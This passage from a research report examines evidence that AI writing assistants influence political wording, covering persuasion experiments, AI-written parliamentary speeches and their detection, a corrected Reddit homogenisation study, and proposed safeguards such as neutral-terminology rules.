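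The suggestions also contained reasons. A claim that the death penalty is unconstitutional gives a person something new to consider, as well as wording to copy. A contested term such as "death tax" also implies an argument, but a much shorter one. Most experiments that change only the label in a survey question find small effects or none. To isolate the effect of a term, researchers would have to give two groups the same suggested sentences with only the name of the tax changed, which they did not do in any of the writing-assistant experiments.

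All the surveys took place soon after the task, so nobody knows whether the changes last for weeks. Jakesch and colleagues thought that the shift in their experiment was probably short-lived. They also noted that it came from a single session, while people use real assistants repeatedly. Repetition could increase the effect of a weak bias, but users could also hear opposing messages from friends and news media between sessions.

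Many everyday assistants may not consistently favour one side. Before Sweden's September 2026 election, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues gave six current models writing tasks in Swedish, such as essays and blog posts, on 107 policy proposals, and collected 148,302 responses (*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, 2026). No model clearly favoured one party. All six came closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, but the differences between the parties were not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. A text's position depended mostly on the issue and the task. ChatGPT stayed neutral or ambivalent more often than the others, and Grok differed most on migration, crime and gender.

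A model like this could still influence debate on a single issue, even if its leanings cancel out across issues. Its developers may not notice the lean. When Abdulhai and colleagues had models revise student essays on self-driving cars, the revised essays tended to favour the cars, although nobody had asked the models to take a side.

Ordinary assistants can also change how political a text sounds without favouring one side. In the main study by Röttger and colleagues, 1,501 UK adults gave their opinions on political proposals, and Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT wrote a paragraph for each opinion. Participants edited only 23% of these paragraphs and preferred them to their own 63% of the time. Other people, who did not know which paragraphs came from a model, rated the writers as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on scales from 0 to 100, when they read the AI versions. These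 ratings do not measure what the writers believed. All three models had similar effects.

If this happens on both sides of an issue, public arguments will sound further apart even though nobody has changed their mind. Abdulhai and colleagues found instead that heavy users of GPT-4o mini were more likely to take no side in essays on money and happiness. The results may differ partly because Röttger and colleagues' participants had to state and defend a position before the model wrote anything, while Abdulhai and colleagues' participants could use the model before making up their minds.

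## AI-written speeches in parliaments

Parliaments publish almost everything their members say, so they are a good place to look for a language model's wording in public speech. In 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, the Conservative MP Luke Evans read out a speech the chatbot had written in the style of Winston Churchill. The BBC's *MP asks chatbot to write a Churchillian speech* called this a possible first for the House of Commons. Evans was open about using ChatGPT, but by 2025 some MPs suspected many of their colleagues of reading out its words without saying so.

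### How "I rise to speak" became suspect

Mike Reader, a Labour MP who uses ChatGPT, plays "ChatGPT Bingo" with his staff. They listen for phrases that suggest a colleague's speech came from the chatbot, such as the opening "I rise to speak in support of". PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI* counted uses of "I rise to speak" in Hansard, the official record of debates. The phrase appeared 601 times in the Commons and the Lords in the first eight months of 2025, compared with 131 times in the same months of 2024 and 227 in 2023.

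In September 2025, during a debate on handing the Chagos Islands to Mauritius, the Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat accused Labour members of reading out "ChatGPT generated press releases". According to The Independent's *Labour MPs accused of using ChatGPT to write speeches*, he repeated "I rise to speak" three times and called it "an Americanism that we don't use". But members first used the phrase in the Commons almost 200 years ago, according to Windows Central's *British politicians are apparently using ChatGPT to write their speeches*. ChatGPT may still have learned to favour the phrase from American speeches, but nobody seems to have tested this.

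The increase also looks larger than it was because Parliament did not sit for about six weeks around the July 2024 general election, so members had less time to speak that year. The phrase became about 2.6 times as common when compared with 2023, rather than 4.6 times when compared with 2024.

About half of the MPs elected in 2024 were new, and new members learn how to open a speech by listening to others. Ruth Fox suggested in the Hansard Society podcast episode *Is Parliament at the root of the country's problems?* (2025) that some of the increase might therefore be "natural imitation". Bhattacharya and Holden Bates also found in *Why are MPs speaking more often but for less time?* (2024) that MPs were already making more frequent, shorter speeches before the election. More speeches mean more opening lines, even if MPs open them the same way as before.

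Imitation and ChatGPT could both be responsible. If a few members read out the chatbot's opening and others copied them, the model would have influenced people who never used it. Yakura and colleagues simulated the spread of words in this way. Separate counts for new and long-serving members would help test the explanations. Separate counts for the two Houses would also help, because the election did not replace members of the Lords. PoliticsHome published only the combined total.

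Other words associated with AI have the same problem. The magazine Pimlico Journal found that "underscores", "streamline" and "navigating" had become much more common in Commons speeches since 2022, according to TechRound's *ChatGPT takes over the Commons*. *How does congressmember use AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tracked similar words in the US Congress over ten years, but warned that an increase in these words cannot prove that members used AI more. People who hear or read such words often enough can start to say them without using AI, as the use of "delve" in podcasts suggests.

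### A detector for parliamentary documents

A detector that weighs hundreds of words depends less on any single habit. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, built one for the UK Parliament and another for Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag. They avoided speeches because transcripts keep traces of spontaneous talk that models don't easily imitate. The UK texts were written statements, which ministers use to make announcements without speaking in the chamber. The Swedish texts were motions, which are written proposals by members.

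To train the detectors, the researchers took 1,400 texts in each language from 2014 to 2020, before the public could use modern chatbots. They had Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite summarise each text and then, in a new session, write a full text from the summary. For half of the UK examples, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote the text instead. The human and AI texts therefore covered the same subjects, so the detectors could not tell them apart by topic.

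Each detector uses a long list of words and pairs of neighbouring words, each with a weight. The starting weight is the number of times the word or pair appears in AI texts minus the number in human texts, divided by the total. A word that appears 30 times in AI texts and 10 times in human ones starts at (30 − 10)/40, or 0.5. Training then adjusts the weights so that the detector mislabels fewer texts. To judge a new text, the detector adds up the weights of the listed words and pairs in it, plus a constant. If the sum is zero or more, it labels the text as AI-written.

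The method is called interpretable because it shows how much each word contributed to the score. One AI-written sentence about the UK's foreign partners scored 13.6. Changing "United Kingdom" to "UK", which the human authors preferred, lowered the score to 8.8. After the researchers replaced several more words, including "uphold" with "protect", it was still 2.9. A politician therefore cannot escape detection just by avoiding one notorious phrase, nor is using it enough to make a text look AI-written.

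The UK detector correctly classified 95% of paragraphs that it had not seen in training, and the Swedish one 97%. They wrongly flagged 6.2% and 4.3% of human-written paragraphs as AI-written. At a 6.2% error rate, 47% of human-written statements with ten paragraphs would have at least one wrongly flagged, if the errors were independent. When the researchers searched recent documents for single AI paragraphs, they therefore counted only those with scores far from zero, where the detectors had been right at least 98% of the time.

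### Rising shares in both parliaments

Suvanto and colleagues then tested 4,209 UK statements and 13,565 Swedish motions from 2021 to April 2026. The table shows the percentage of documents flagged as AI-written, first based on the whole document and then based on whether at least one paragraph was flagged. Swedish figures are for the parliamentary session that began in the autumn of the year shown.

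| Year | UK, whole text | UK, any paragraph | Sweden, whole text | Sweden, any paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.13% | 2.35% | 0.03% | 0.99% |
| 2022 | 0.13% | 3.51% | 0.11% | 1.66% |
| 2023 | 0.13% | 4.44% | 1.85% | 4.06% |
| 2024 | 0.29% | 6.09% | 4.73% | 7.99% |
| 2025 | 0.23% | 8.09% | 6.47% | 9.43% |
| 2026, to April | 2.12% | 15.45% | – | – |

Every detection in the first row is a false alarm, because those documents predate ChatGPT. The whole-text method produced only one false alarm in each country. The paragraph method produced more, so about 2 of the 15 percentage points for the UK in 2026 are probably errors. The UK share also rose by more than a percentage point in 2022, although ChatGPT was available only in the last month of that year, so changes of that size can evidently occur without AI. The later increases are much too large to explain this way.

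The evidence for texts written mostly by a model is stronger in Sweden than in the UK. The Swedish whole-text share grew steadily over several sessions, while the UK share barely changed until 2026, and the figure for that year probably represents fewer than ten statements. The detectors may also exaggerate the growth, because they were trained on the output of 2026 models and could have missed some texts written with older ones. It is unclear how well they detect human drafts that a model has only polished, since all the AI texts in their training data were written from summaries.

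The UK documents were written statements, which ministers publish but officials usually draft, so the UK results are better evidence about government departments than about ordinary members. News reports nonetheless presented the study as evidence about MPs. Holyrood's *AI use is on the up by MPs* (2026), for example, described the UK documents as motions. The Swedish motions are better evidence of what politicians and their staff do. The researchers found no significant differences between parties, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions*, and none of the documents disclosed the use of AI.

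### Estimating a share and accusing a speaker

A detector can estimate the share of AI-written texts quite accurately even if it is wrong about many of the texts it flags. Suppose 100 of 1,000 speeches are AI-written, and a detector flags 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the other 900. It flags 90 AI-written speeches and 18 human-written ones, or 10.8% of the total, close to the true share of 10%.

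Researchers who know both error rates can correct the estimate. They subtract the false positive rate from the flagged share, then divide by the difference between the detection rate and the false positive rate. Here that gives (10.8 − 2)/(90 − 2), or 10%. The correction cannot show whether a particular person's speech was AI-written, because 18 of the 108 flagged speeches, or one in six, had a human author and the detector does not identify which ones.

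Accusations are more likely to be false when few people use AI. If only 10 of the 1,000 speeches were AI-written, the same detector would flag 9 of them and about 20 human ones, so two-thirds of the accusations would be false. Frequent speakers are also more likely to be falsely accused. Someone who writes 50 speeches without AI would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. They probably are not, because a person whose natural style resembles a model's may be flagged repeatedly.

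In the UK, the paragraph method flagged 243 of roughly 4,200 statements, according to Holyrood. At the 2021 error rate, nearly 100 of these would be false alarms. The rising share of flagged statements would still be good evidence that people were using models more, but a journalist who published all 243 names would be wrong about two in five. Suvanto and colleagues argue that an interpretable detector is safer because people can inspect the reasons for an accusation. Inspection could expose a result that depends on a few odd words, but a person can also write a paragraph full of phrases that models often use.

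### Estimates for speeches

Despite the difficulties with transcripts, The Economist ran parliamentary contributions of more than 100 words through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, and published the results in September 2026. *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that Pangram flagged as much as 20% of what members of Canada's House of Commons said in late 2025, the second-highest rate among the legislatures compared. In British debates, it flagged about one word in ten, according to *Ovo su političari kojima umjetna inteligencija piše govore* (Jutarnji list, 2026), a Croatian reprint of the Economist article.

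Canadian members gave mixed accounts of their own AI use. The Conservative Sandra Cobena said that "of course" parliamentarians were using AI. Her party colleague Luc Berthold said he used it for research and would keep a sentence if it was "really good", but he said it usually could not capture how he wanted to express himself. Others said they did not use it.

In *MPs increasingly relying on digital asbestos* ("digital asbestos" means AI), Smith (2026), a journalist who covers Canada's parliament, at first doubted the Canadian figure. Smith pointed out that detectors make mistakes and that members often read out talking points from their leaders' offices. Formulaic human writing might look like a model's. Shared scripts can also inflate the figure even when the detector makes no mistakes. If one aide uses ChatGPT to draft a script and twenty members read it out, the AI-written words enter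 the record twenty times.

*If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies* (Allen, 2026) used the AI detector Pangram to test 300 extracts from speeches given in the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, after ChatGPT's release. To check whether Pangram mistakes parliamentary language for AI writing, the study also tested 300 extracts of similar length and type from before the release. Pangram flagged 43 of the later extracts and none of the earlier ones. The flagged share of later extracts rose from 1% in 2024–25 to 15% in early 2026 and 27% after that year's election.

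Pangram's spokesperson put its false positive rate at 0.01%, according to beSpacific's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026). Allen's test found no false positives in 300 texts, which is consistent with that rate but doesn't confirm it, because a true rate of 1% would still give that result about 5% of the time. Even at 1%, only about 3 of the 43 later positives would be false, so Allen's evidence that members read out AI-written text is strong. The evidence that any one member did so is weaker, and testing old speeches cannot show whether false positives have become more common as people pick up models' habits.

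### Similar phrases in Mexico's Congress

The evidence from Mexico combines a survey with a search for phrases typical of AI writing. Sergio Bárcena, a researcher at the university Tec de Monterrey, and his team first surveyed advisers who help write speeches and bills in the Mexico City Congress. TecScience's *ChatGPT in Mexican Congress* reports that AI use was already common, especially among younger advisers, and that they mostly used it for tasks such as summarising. Bárcena did not expect legislators to be as frank, because the media attack those who admit to using ChatGPT.

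His team therefore examined speeches by federal deputies and senators for what they call "linguistic traces". These included numbered lists of points, the words "clear", "vision" and "strengthen", and constructions such as "not only… but…". The traces were significantly more common from the second half of 2024, particularly from September, than in speeches from 2021.

The same doubts arise as in the UK. A new federal Congress took office that September, and its members may have brought different habits. Politicians also used words such as "vision" long before ChatGPT. TecScience gives no counts or error rates, so readers can't judge the size of the change. The survey makes AI a more plausible cause, but it covered the city's advisers, while many of the speeches came from the federal Congress. Bárcena is more confident and regards the traces as evidence that legislators at both levels use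 AI tools.

### What a speech takes for granted

Model-written speeches may also differ from politicians' own in their presuppositions, the claims a speaker treats as already known. "Make America great again" presupposes that America was once great and no longer is. Denying the sentence doesn't remove the presupposition, since "We will not make America great again" still implies that it was great before. Listeners may examine such a claim less carefully than one the speaker states openly, and to challenge it they have to interrupt the speaker's point to dispute something else.

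*ChatGPT for President!* (Garassino, Brocca and Masia, 2025) compared presuppositions in eight real speeches with those in eight texts by ChatGPT-4. The speeches were by Emmanuel Macron and Marine Le Pen in France and Elly Schlein and Giorgia Meloni in Italy, and were given at rallies and other public events rather than in parliament. For each speech, the researchers gave the model the politician's name and party, the opening lines, and a topic, either immigration or the European Union. They counted only presuppositions with debatable political content, such as an attack on an opponent or an opinion about policy.

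ChatGPT's texts contained more presuppositions per 1,000 words than the real speeches. Many depended on verbs that imply a change, such as "build", "protect" and "strengthen". A promise to build a fairer Europe, for example, takes for granted that Europe is not fair enough now. Six such verbs carried presuppositions 17 times in the texts written as Schlein and twice in her real speeches, although the real extracts were about 50% longer. The difference was much smaller for Macron, with 13 in ChatGPT's texts and 10 in his real speeches.

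Politicians used presuppositions to attack more often than ChatGPT did. When Meloni promised to smash "the Euromonster", she treated the monster's existence as settled. ChatGPT mostly used presuppositions to express positions on issues, in much the same way for all four politicians.

The result is a useful lead, but 16 texts and four politicians are too few for a reliable estimate for political speeches in general. Two of the researchers identified the presuppositions and kept those they could agree on, but did not calculate how often they had agreed at this first step. The model tested was from February 2024 and wrote almost the entire text, so a politician who asks a current model to shorten a draft might get quite different results. The study did not test whether audiences accepted the presuppositions.

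Some contested terms, such as "Russia's unprovoked invasion", also contain presuppositions. But a text can contain many more presuppositions without any change in its contested terms. For example, "strengthen our borders" and "build a fairer Europe" both contain presuppositions, but neither is one side's name for something the other side calls by a different name.

### Stock phrases are not contested terms

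The evidence from parliaments is mostly about stock phrases, which speakers of any party can use. "I rise to speak" fits a speech for or against any bill. If it spreads, speeches become more alike, but nobody has to accept an opponent's description of a policy. Any party can also use the words that Bárcena's team tracked, such as "vision" and "strengthen".

None of these studies measured whether contested terms changed in AI-assisted speeches. Suvanto and colleagues estimated how many documents contained AI text but did not examine which side's terms they used. The experiment in which models rewrote speeches from the US Congress did not count contested terms either.

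Garassino and colleagues' examples suggest how stock phrases could spread while partisan differences remain. ChatGPT used "build" and "Europe" together in texts for three of the four politicians. Writing as Le Pen, it called for a Europe that listens to its peoples; as Macron, a stronger and more united one; and as Schlein, a fairer and more humane one. The model used the same sentence framework each time but filled it with ideas that suited the politician. This resembles mirroring, but the researchers had told the model whom to imitate, and they did not count rival names for the same policy.

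Politicians may also choose contested terms more carefully than stock phrases, because contested terms signal which party a speaker belongs to. Party offices that supply talking points can choose those terms before a member drafts a speech with a language model. The model's influence on vocabulary could be stronger on minor issues, where a busy member has no settled vocabulary and the party has sent no talking points.

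Researchers could test whether language models change politicians' vocabulary by comparing speeches flagged as AI-written with unflagged speeches by the same politician on the same subject. They would first have to remove the contested terms from the detector's word list. Otherwise, if the detector counted "undocumented" rather than "illegal" as a sign of AI writing, it would be more likely to flag speeches containing "undocumented", which would itself create a difference between the two groups.

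An easier test could use the public data from Suvanto and colleagues, which pair human texts with AI versions on the same subject. Researchers could count how often the AI version uses a rival term in place of a contested term from the original. They would also need to check the summaries, because the model might already have replaced the term there. The test would measure the models' default wording, but not how many politicians would keep that wording in a speech.

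## A Reddit finding that its author overturned

In August 2026, Fengming Liu's *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization and Shared Language Technology* (2026) analysed 6,056,593 Reddit comments and reported that conservatives had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT's release, while progressives had not. That November, Liu and Shu (2026) reanalysed the same comments in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* and found no such effect. The original measure had mostly tracked the length of the comments.

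The comments were posted from January 2019 to December 2025 on r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal, two forums where people ask one political side questions and members of both sides reply. Liu sorted users into left and right by their "flair", a label such as "Social Conservative" that users choose to display next to their names.

### Comparing comments as lists of numbers

Liu compared the comments' embeddings, as Sourati and colleagues had done with speeches. The language model DeBERTa-v3 represents each word or part of a word as a list of 768 numbers that depends partly on the surrounding words, and Liu averaged these lists to get one embedding for each comment. Comments with similar content should have similar embeddings.

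Cosine similarity measures how close two lists of numbers are. The calculation scales each list so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1, then multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. For the lists (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), the similarity is 0.48 + 0.48, or 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. A group's score for a month is the average similarity over all pairs of its comments.

DeBERTa was not trained to compare whole texts, and it gives nearly all texts similar lists of numbers. Two random comments from these forums have an average similarity score of 0.924 with DeBERTa, compared with 0.111 with mpnet and 0.520 with BGE, which were both trained for such comparisons. A high score therefore means little without the same model's average for random pairs. This also applies to the scores above 0.95 that Sourati and colleagues took as a sign that rewriting had preserved the meaning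 of speeches.

### A jump that depended on the earlier trend

Liu's main method was an interrupted time series, which fits one trend before an event and another after it, then measures the gap between them at the date of the event. The equation is:

similarity = α + βt + γ·Post + δ·t·Post

t counts months from ChatGPT's release, and Post is 0 before the release and 1 after it. β is the earlier trend, δ is the change in that trend, and γ is the jump. The jump was 0.0081 for conservatives in r/AskConservatives and about zero for progressives in r/AskALiberal.

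"More alike" meant more alike than the earlier trend predicted. The conservatives' average score was lower after ChatGPT's release (0.9233) than before it (0.9289). The score had been falling by about 0.0005 a month before the release and almost stopped falling afterward.

The method can show a false jump at ChatGPT's release if a decline ended well before it. Suppose a group's score falls steadily from 0.940 to 0.920 during 2019 and 2020, then stays at 0.920. A straight line fitted to the scores from 2019 through 2022 falls by 0.005 a year and ends at 0.915. The real score is still 0.920, so the method shows a jump of 0.005 at the release, although the score hasn't changed for two years.

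Liu also used difference-in-differences, the method Djourelova applied to newspapers. Here it subtracts the progressives' change from the conservatives', assuming the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. Within r/AskConservatives, the result was −0.0053 when both groups shared one trend and +0.0077 when each had its own. Liu had good reason to prefer separate trends, since the conservatives' score had clearly been falling faster before ChatGPT. But the finding then depended on the assumption that this decline would have continued.

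The August paper already contained a reason to doubt its finding. Liu repeated the analysis with 2,377 dates as the supposed turning point. If ChatGPT had caused a sudden break, its release date should have produced one of the largest jumps, but 1,194 other dates produced larger ones, which put the release date at the 49.8th percentile.

In August, Liu interpreted this as AI's influence building up gradually. An index that rose with each of seven model releases fitted the data better than a single break did. But almost anything that grew steadily over those years would resemble the index, so the fit was weak evidence that AI was the cause.

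### The comments had become shorter

The average comment by conservatives in r/AskConservatives shrank from 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stayed at about that length. Liu and Shu tested whether shorter comments could have produced the original result. They took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and cut each one to its first 150, 80, 40, 20 and 10 words. The average similarity was 0.968 at 150 words and 0.904 at 10, although the comments were the same. That difference of 0.064 is eight times the jump reported in the August paper.

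Averaging helps explain the effect. The average of a hundred dice rolls is usually closer to 3.5 than the average of five. Similarly, a long comment mixes many words, so its averaged list tends to be closer to that of a typical text. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) likewise argues that the root cause is how models combine many words into one list, not length alone. *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023) reports that repeating a document changes its embedding, even though the repetition adds no information.

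Liu and Shu then replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, taken from any month and either side. This kept each group's pattern of lengths but removed its topics, authors and politics. The difference between conservatives in r/AskConservatives and progressives in r/AskALiberal was still 0.0072 on average, or 81% of the 0.0089 in the real data. In another test, they took comments from a single pool and cut them to the lengths each group had used each month. This reproduced 78% of the difference.

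### The corrected measure and its results

The average similarity of all pairs, H, has a convenient formula:

H = (|s|² − n) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of comments, s is the sum of their scaled lists, and |s|² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in s. For example, three comments with the lists (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) have the sum (2.4, 1.4), so |s|² is 5.76 + 1.96, or 7.72, and H is (7.72 − 3)/6, or 0.787. The scores of the three pairs are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.96, which also average 0.787.

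The corrected measure sorts comments into five bands of length, with boundaries at 15, 28, 47 and 86 words. It calculates H separately within each band and averages the five results:

corrected H = (H₁ + H₂ + H₃ + H₄ + H₅) / 5

Suppose there were only two length bands, and in both 2019 and 2022 short comments scored 0.90 among themselves and long ones 0.96. The corrected measure would be 0.93 in both years. The original measure would fall if people wrote more short comments, because more of the pairs would be short. The correction is imperfect because the top band includes everything from a long paragraph to an essay.

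With the corrected measure, Liu and Shu found no break after ChatGPT's release in either camp and no reliable difference between left and right. In a sample of 915,225 comments, the correction cut the difference measured with DeBERTa from 3.96 standard deviations of the monthly scores to 1.09, which was not statistically significant. When they applied the corrected measure to all 6,056,593 comments using mpnet, they estimated the difference at zero with a trend that started in 2019. With a trend that started in 2021, the estimate was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.16).

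The August paper had also found no shift among people who posted both before and after ChatGPT's release, and concluded that the community had changed rather than individual writers. But that analysis used a different kind of embedding from the main one, so the two results were not comparable. There is also no longer an overall shift to explain, so the conclusion about the community no longer has support.

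### Left and right had already converged

The two camps did become more alike, but this happened before ChatGPT was released. To measure the distance between them, Liu and Shu added the average similarity within the left to the average similarity within the right, then subtracted twice the average similarity between the two. If pairs within each side score 0.120 and mixed pairs score 0.113, the distance is 0.120 + 0.120 − 0.226, or 0.014. They also calculated this distance within each length band.

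The distance fell from 0.0145 in 2019 to 0.0018 in 2022 in r/AskConservatives, and from 0.0080 to 0.0025 in r/AskALiberal. After ChatGPT's release, the distance stayed flat in r/AskConservatives and rose slightly in r/AskALiberal. A classifier's results changed in the same way. Given one comment from each side in r/AskConservatives, it could tell which was which 69% of the time at first and 57% later, compared with 50% for guessing.

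Liu and Shu did not test why this happened. Some of the change may come from new members, or from both sides discussing the same subjects. In the master's project *When Words Divide*, Yitzchak (2026) found the opposite trend in partisan forums such as r/Democrats and r/Conservative. Between 2008 and 2023, the two sides increasingly used the same political words in different contexts. The project had about ten times as much text from the right as from the left, so its results are less secure. But the two findings are compatible, because people who answer each other in a shared forum may come to write about similar things while separate partisan forums diverge.

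### What the null result leaves open

Liu and Shu's corrected result leaves open whether ChatGPT affected these forums. They had no record of who used a model, and an average over all pairs can easily miss a change among a minority. If AI drafted 10% of comments, only 1% of pairs would be two AI-drafted comments. If those pairs scored 0.2 higher than others and mixed pairs did not change, the overall average would rise by 0.002.

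The result is even weaker evidence about contested terms, because embeddings hardly change when one name for a thing replaces another. Models could therefore steer public vocabulary without any sign of homogenisation in this measure.

Comments also become more alike when more people discuss the same news. Liu and Shu chose 30 US political events in advance and found that similarity rose in the week of an event and the week after, but the effect was gone by the sixth week. In r/AskALiberal, the largest rise came in the week of October 7, 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel. Researchers who compare the years before and after ChatGPT's release can mistake the effect of such events for an effect of AI, even after correcting for length.

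### Whether other studies have the same problem

Liu and Shu examined 31 studies that used embeddings to measure homogenisation or diversity, and judged that 10 had at least a medium risk of a length error. This risk was more common in studies that compared different periods (6 of 12) than in those that compared groups at one time (4 of 19), because people's typical text length often changes over time. They could not confirm that any of the 12 studies of change over time had adjusted its similarity scores for length. The ratings identify studies that need checking, but do not establish that their results are wrong.

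The error can also appear when texts get longer. On two technical question-and-answer sites in the Stack Exchange network, answers became slightly longer after ChatGPT's release. The original kind of measure showed a clear rise in similarity on both sites, but random answers of the same length showed the same rise.

The petition site Change.org gave its AI writing tool to users in the United States, Britain and Canada 11 weeks before users in Australia got it. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) used this delay to estimate the tool's effects in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*. Access raised the average similarity of petitions by 0.056, from 0.240. It also made the median petition 49% longer, which could explain part of the rise in similarity.

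Some of the effect on petitions is probably real. Corpus and colleagues estimated that AI had written more than half of the petitions by people with access, all using one model with the same hidden instructions. Verbs such as "implement" and "establish" also became more common in petition titles, where "stop" and "let" had dominated. Replacing each petition with a random one of the same length would show how much of the rise remains. The same check would suit *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026), which compares the similarity of reviews in the seven days before and after certain events.

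Randomised experiments are less vulnerable. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, people given a story idea by a model wrote more similar stories than people who had no help. Liu and Shu found the same effect with all three of their models, including DeBERTa. But a correction can introduce its own error. One common correction, which subtracts the average embedding from every text and rescales the result, reversed the effect.

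Studies that avoid embeddings can still have other problems. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) counted four-word phrases that appeared in at least two papers from the same year of a conference on human–computer interaction. The share of such phrases averaged 0.39% from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39% in 2026. The rise began before ChatGPT was released and ended when AI use was probably most common. Sourati and colleagues' evidence of less varied complexity in writing doesn't rely on embeddings either, but one of their measures, the share of distinct words, tends to fall as a text gets longer.

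Length might also affect counts of partisan phrases, because a comment with none counts as neutral and a longer comment has more room for one. Wang and colleagues compared the change in people's comments around ChatGPT's release with the change in the same months a year earlier. Liberals' and conservatives' comments each moved about 0.003 further towards their own side, on a scale from −1 to 1. The shift was concentrated among less active users, whose comments also became longer, so some of the apparent polarisation could come from length. Comparing equally long comments would test this.

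### A study that could answer the question

A better study of political vocabulary would directly count pairs of contested terms. Researchers would choose the pairs and publish the list before looking at the results, so they could not pick only those that had changed. Both terms in a pair would have to name the same thing, as "estate tax" and "death tax" do but "illegal immigrants" and "immigrants" do not. The researchers would exclude quotations and arguments about the words themselves from the counts.

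The main measure would be one term's share of the total uses of both terms in a pair. If people write "estate tax" 30 times and "death tax" 20 times, the share for "estate tax" is 60%. If a new bill triples the discussion and the counts rise to 90 and 60, the share is still 60%. Longer comments would also raise both counts without changing the share. The researchers would separately count descriptions that avoid both terms, because the AP's writers often left out legal status after the agency banned "illegal immigrant".

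The study would need to follow the same people over time. In r/AskConservatives, 73% of the comments after ChatGPT's release came from people who had not posted there before it, so the forum's vocabulary could have changed even if no individual's did. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) dealt with this problem in a study of programming contest code by restricting the analysis to people who had competed before ChatGPT. Their code still became more alike in structure, most of all in routine details that programmers probably leave to an AI assistant. The choice between two contested terms may be a similar detail for a writer who has no preference.

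Researchers would also need a way to identify each person's political side without using the words under study. Karjus and Cuskley (2023), in *Evolving linguistic divergence on polarizing social media*, sorted 10,986 US Twitter users by the news outlets they followed. They counted users as left-leaning if they followed at least two left-leaning outlets and none from any other category, and applied a similar rule for the right. This leaves out people who follow a mixture of outlets. Those people may be the most open to a model's default wording, so a new study should include them as a third group.

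People's exposure to a model would have to differ for reasons unrelated to their politics or writing, as it does in a staggered launch like Change.org's, where users in some countries get the tool before others. The researchers would compare everyone who had access with everyone who did not, whether or not they used the tool. Before the launch, they would run sample drafts through the tool to find out which term it favours in each pair, perhaps with the log-odds score that Yakura and colleagues used for "delve". Pairs in which it favours neither term would serve as a check, because a steering effect should not change people's choice between those terms.

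With these data, the possible effects would look different. The table gives invented shares of "estate tax" for a tool that favours that term.

| Effect of the tool | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 80% | 20% |
| Steering towards "estate tax" | 90% | 30% |
| Homogenisation across the parties | 60% | 40% |
| Mirroring that strengthens each side's habit | 90% | 10% |

The study would have to be large. Suppose the tool changed the share by five percentage points from 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 3,000 uses of the pair in each of four groups: people with and without access, before and after the launch. Detecting a change of one point would require 25 times as many. Repeated uses by one person are not independent, which raises these numbers further. Combining many pairs would help, but most people seldom write about estate taxes.

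A survey can include people who rarely post about politics. *What Would You Say?* (Schulz, 2024) asked US adults whether they would, might or would not use each of 20 political phrases, such as "systemic racism" and "snowflake". Some imagined talking to a close friend, and others to a stranger or to the most liberal or most conservative person they talk to. A statistical model then scored each person on how far their phrases leaned left or right and on how readily they used political phrases at all.

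People said they would use fewer political phrases with a stranger than with a friend. Liberals and conservatives both shifted towards the other side's phrases when they imagined talking to someone from that side. Since the imagined listener changes the answers, a study of AI's influence would have to keep that listener the same in every survey. What people say they would write is also an imperfect guide to what they do write. Schulz compared the answers with real posts by 148 Twitter users, and the correlation between the two measures of political leaning was only 0.29, partly because most users had few political posts to analyse.

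To study AI, researchers could replace the single phrases with contested pairs and survey people before they get a writing tool and again months later. They would also collect text the same people write without the tool. If only the AI-assisted text changes, the tool is supplying the words, but if the unassisted text and survey answers change too, people have begun to adopt them.

People without access to such tools are becoming harder to find. By early 2026, some visitors to Change.org's home page could no longer choose to start a petition without AI. A company could still run the study without an AI-free group by randomly giving users versions of its tool that favour different terms.

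## Safeguards: wording rules, audits, varied suggestions and disclosure

A company that can randomly assign users "estate tax" or "death tax" in an experiment can also choose one term for everyone. The AP made such a choice in 2013 and announced it. AI developers now publish their own rules, which affect the first link in the chain, how a model's wording differs from the user's. Outsiders can check the results by counting words. Writing tools could offer several terms instead of one, and labels could disclose that a model helped. There is little direct evidence on how well these safeguards work for contested terms, and two of their goals conflict because a model that stops repeating each side's words has to give both sides the same ones.

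### Rules about neutral terms

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, and the company uses it in training them. By default, Claude should "adopt neutral terminology over politically-loaded terminology where possible". It should also give balanced information, keep to the facts and avoid volunteering political opinions. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, also included an instruction to use neutral terms.

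The rule doesn't list any terms, so the model has to judge which words are loaded. The AP's editors had to make the same judgement about "undocumented", but they made one written decision, while a model's judgement can differ between two conversations on the same day.

Operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can also change this default, and Anthropic thinks the model should generally comply. For example, a debate-practice service could turn off balanced perspectives. A political party could presumably commission a speech-writing tool that uses the party's own vocabulary. The rule therefore mainly helps people who use the general chatbot, and does little to stop an organisation from steering its own members' language.

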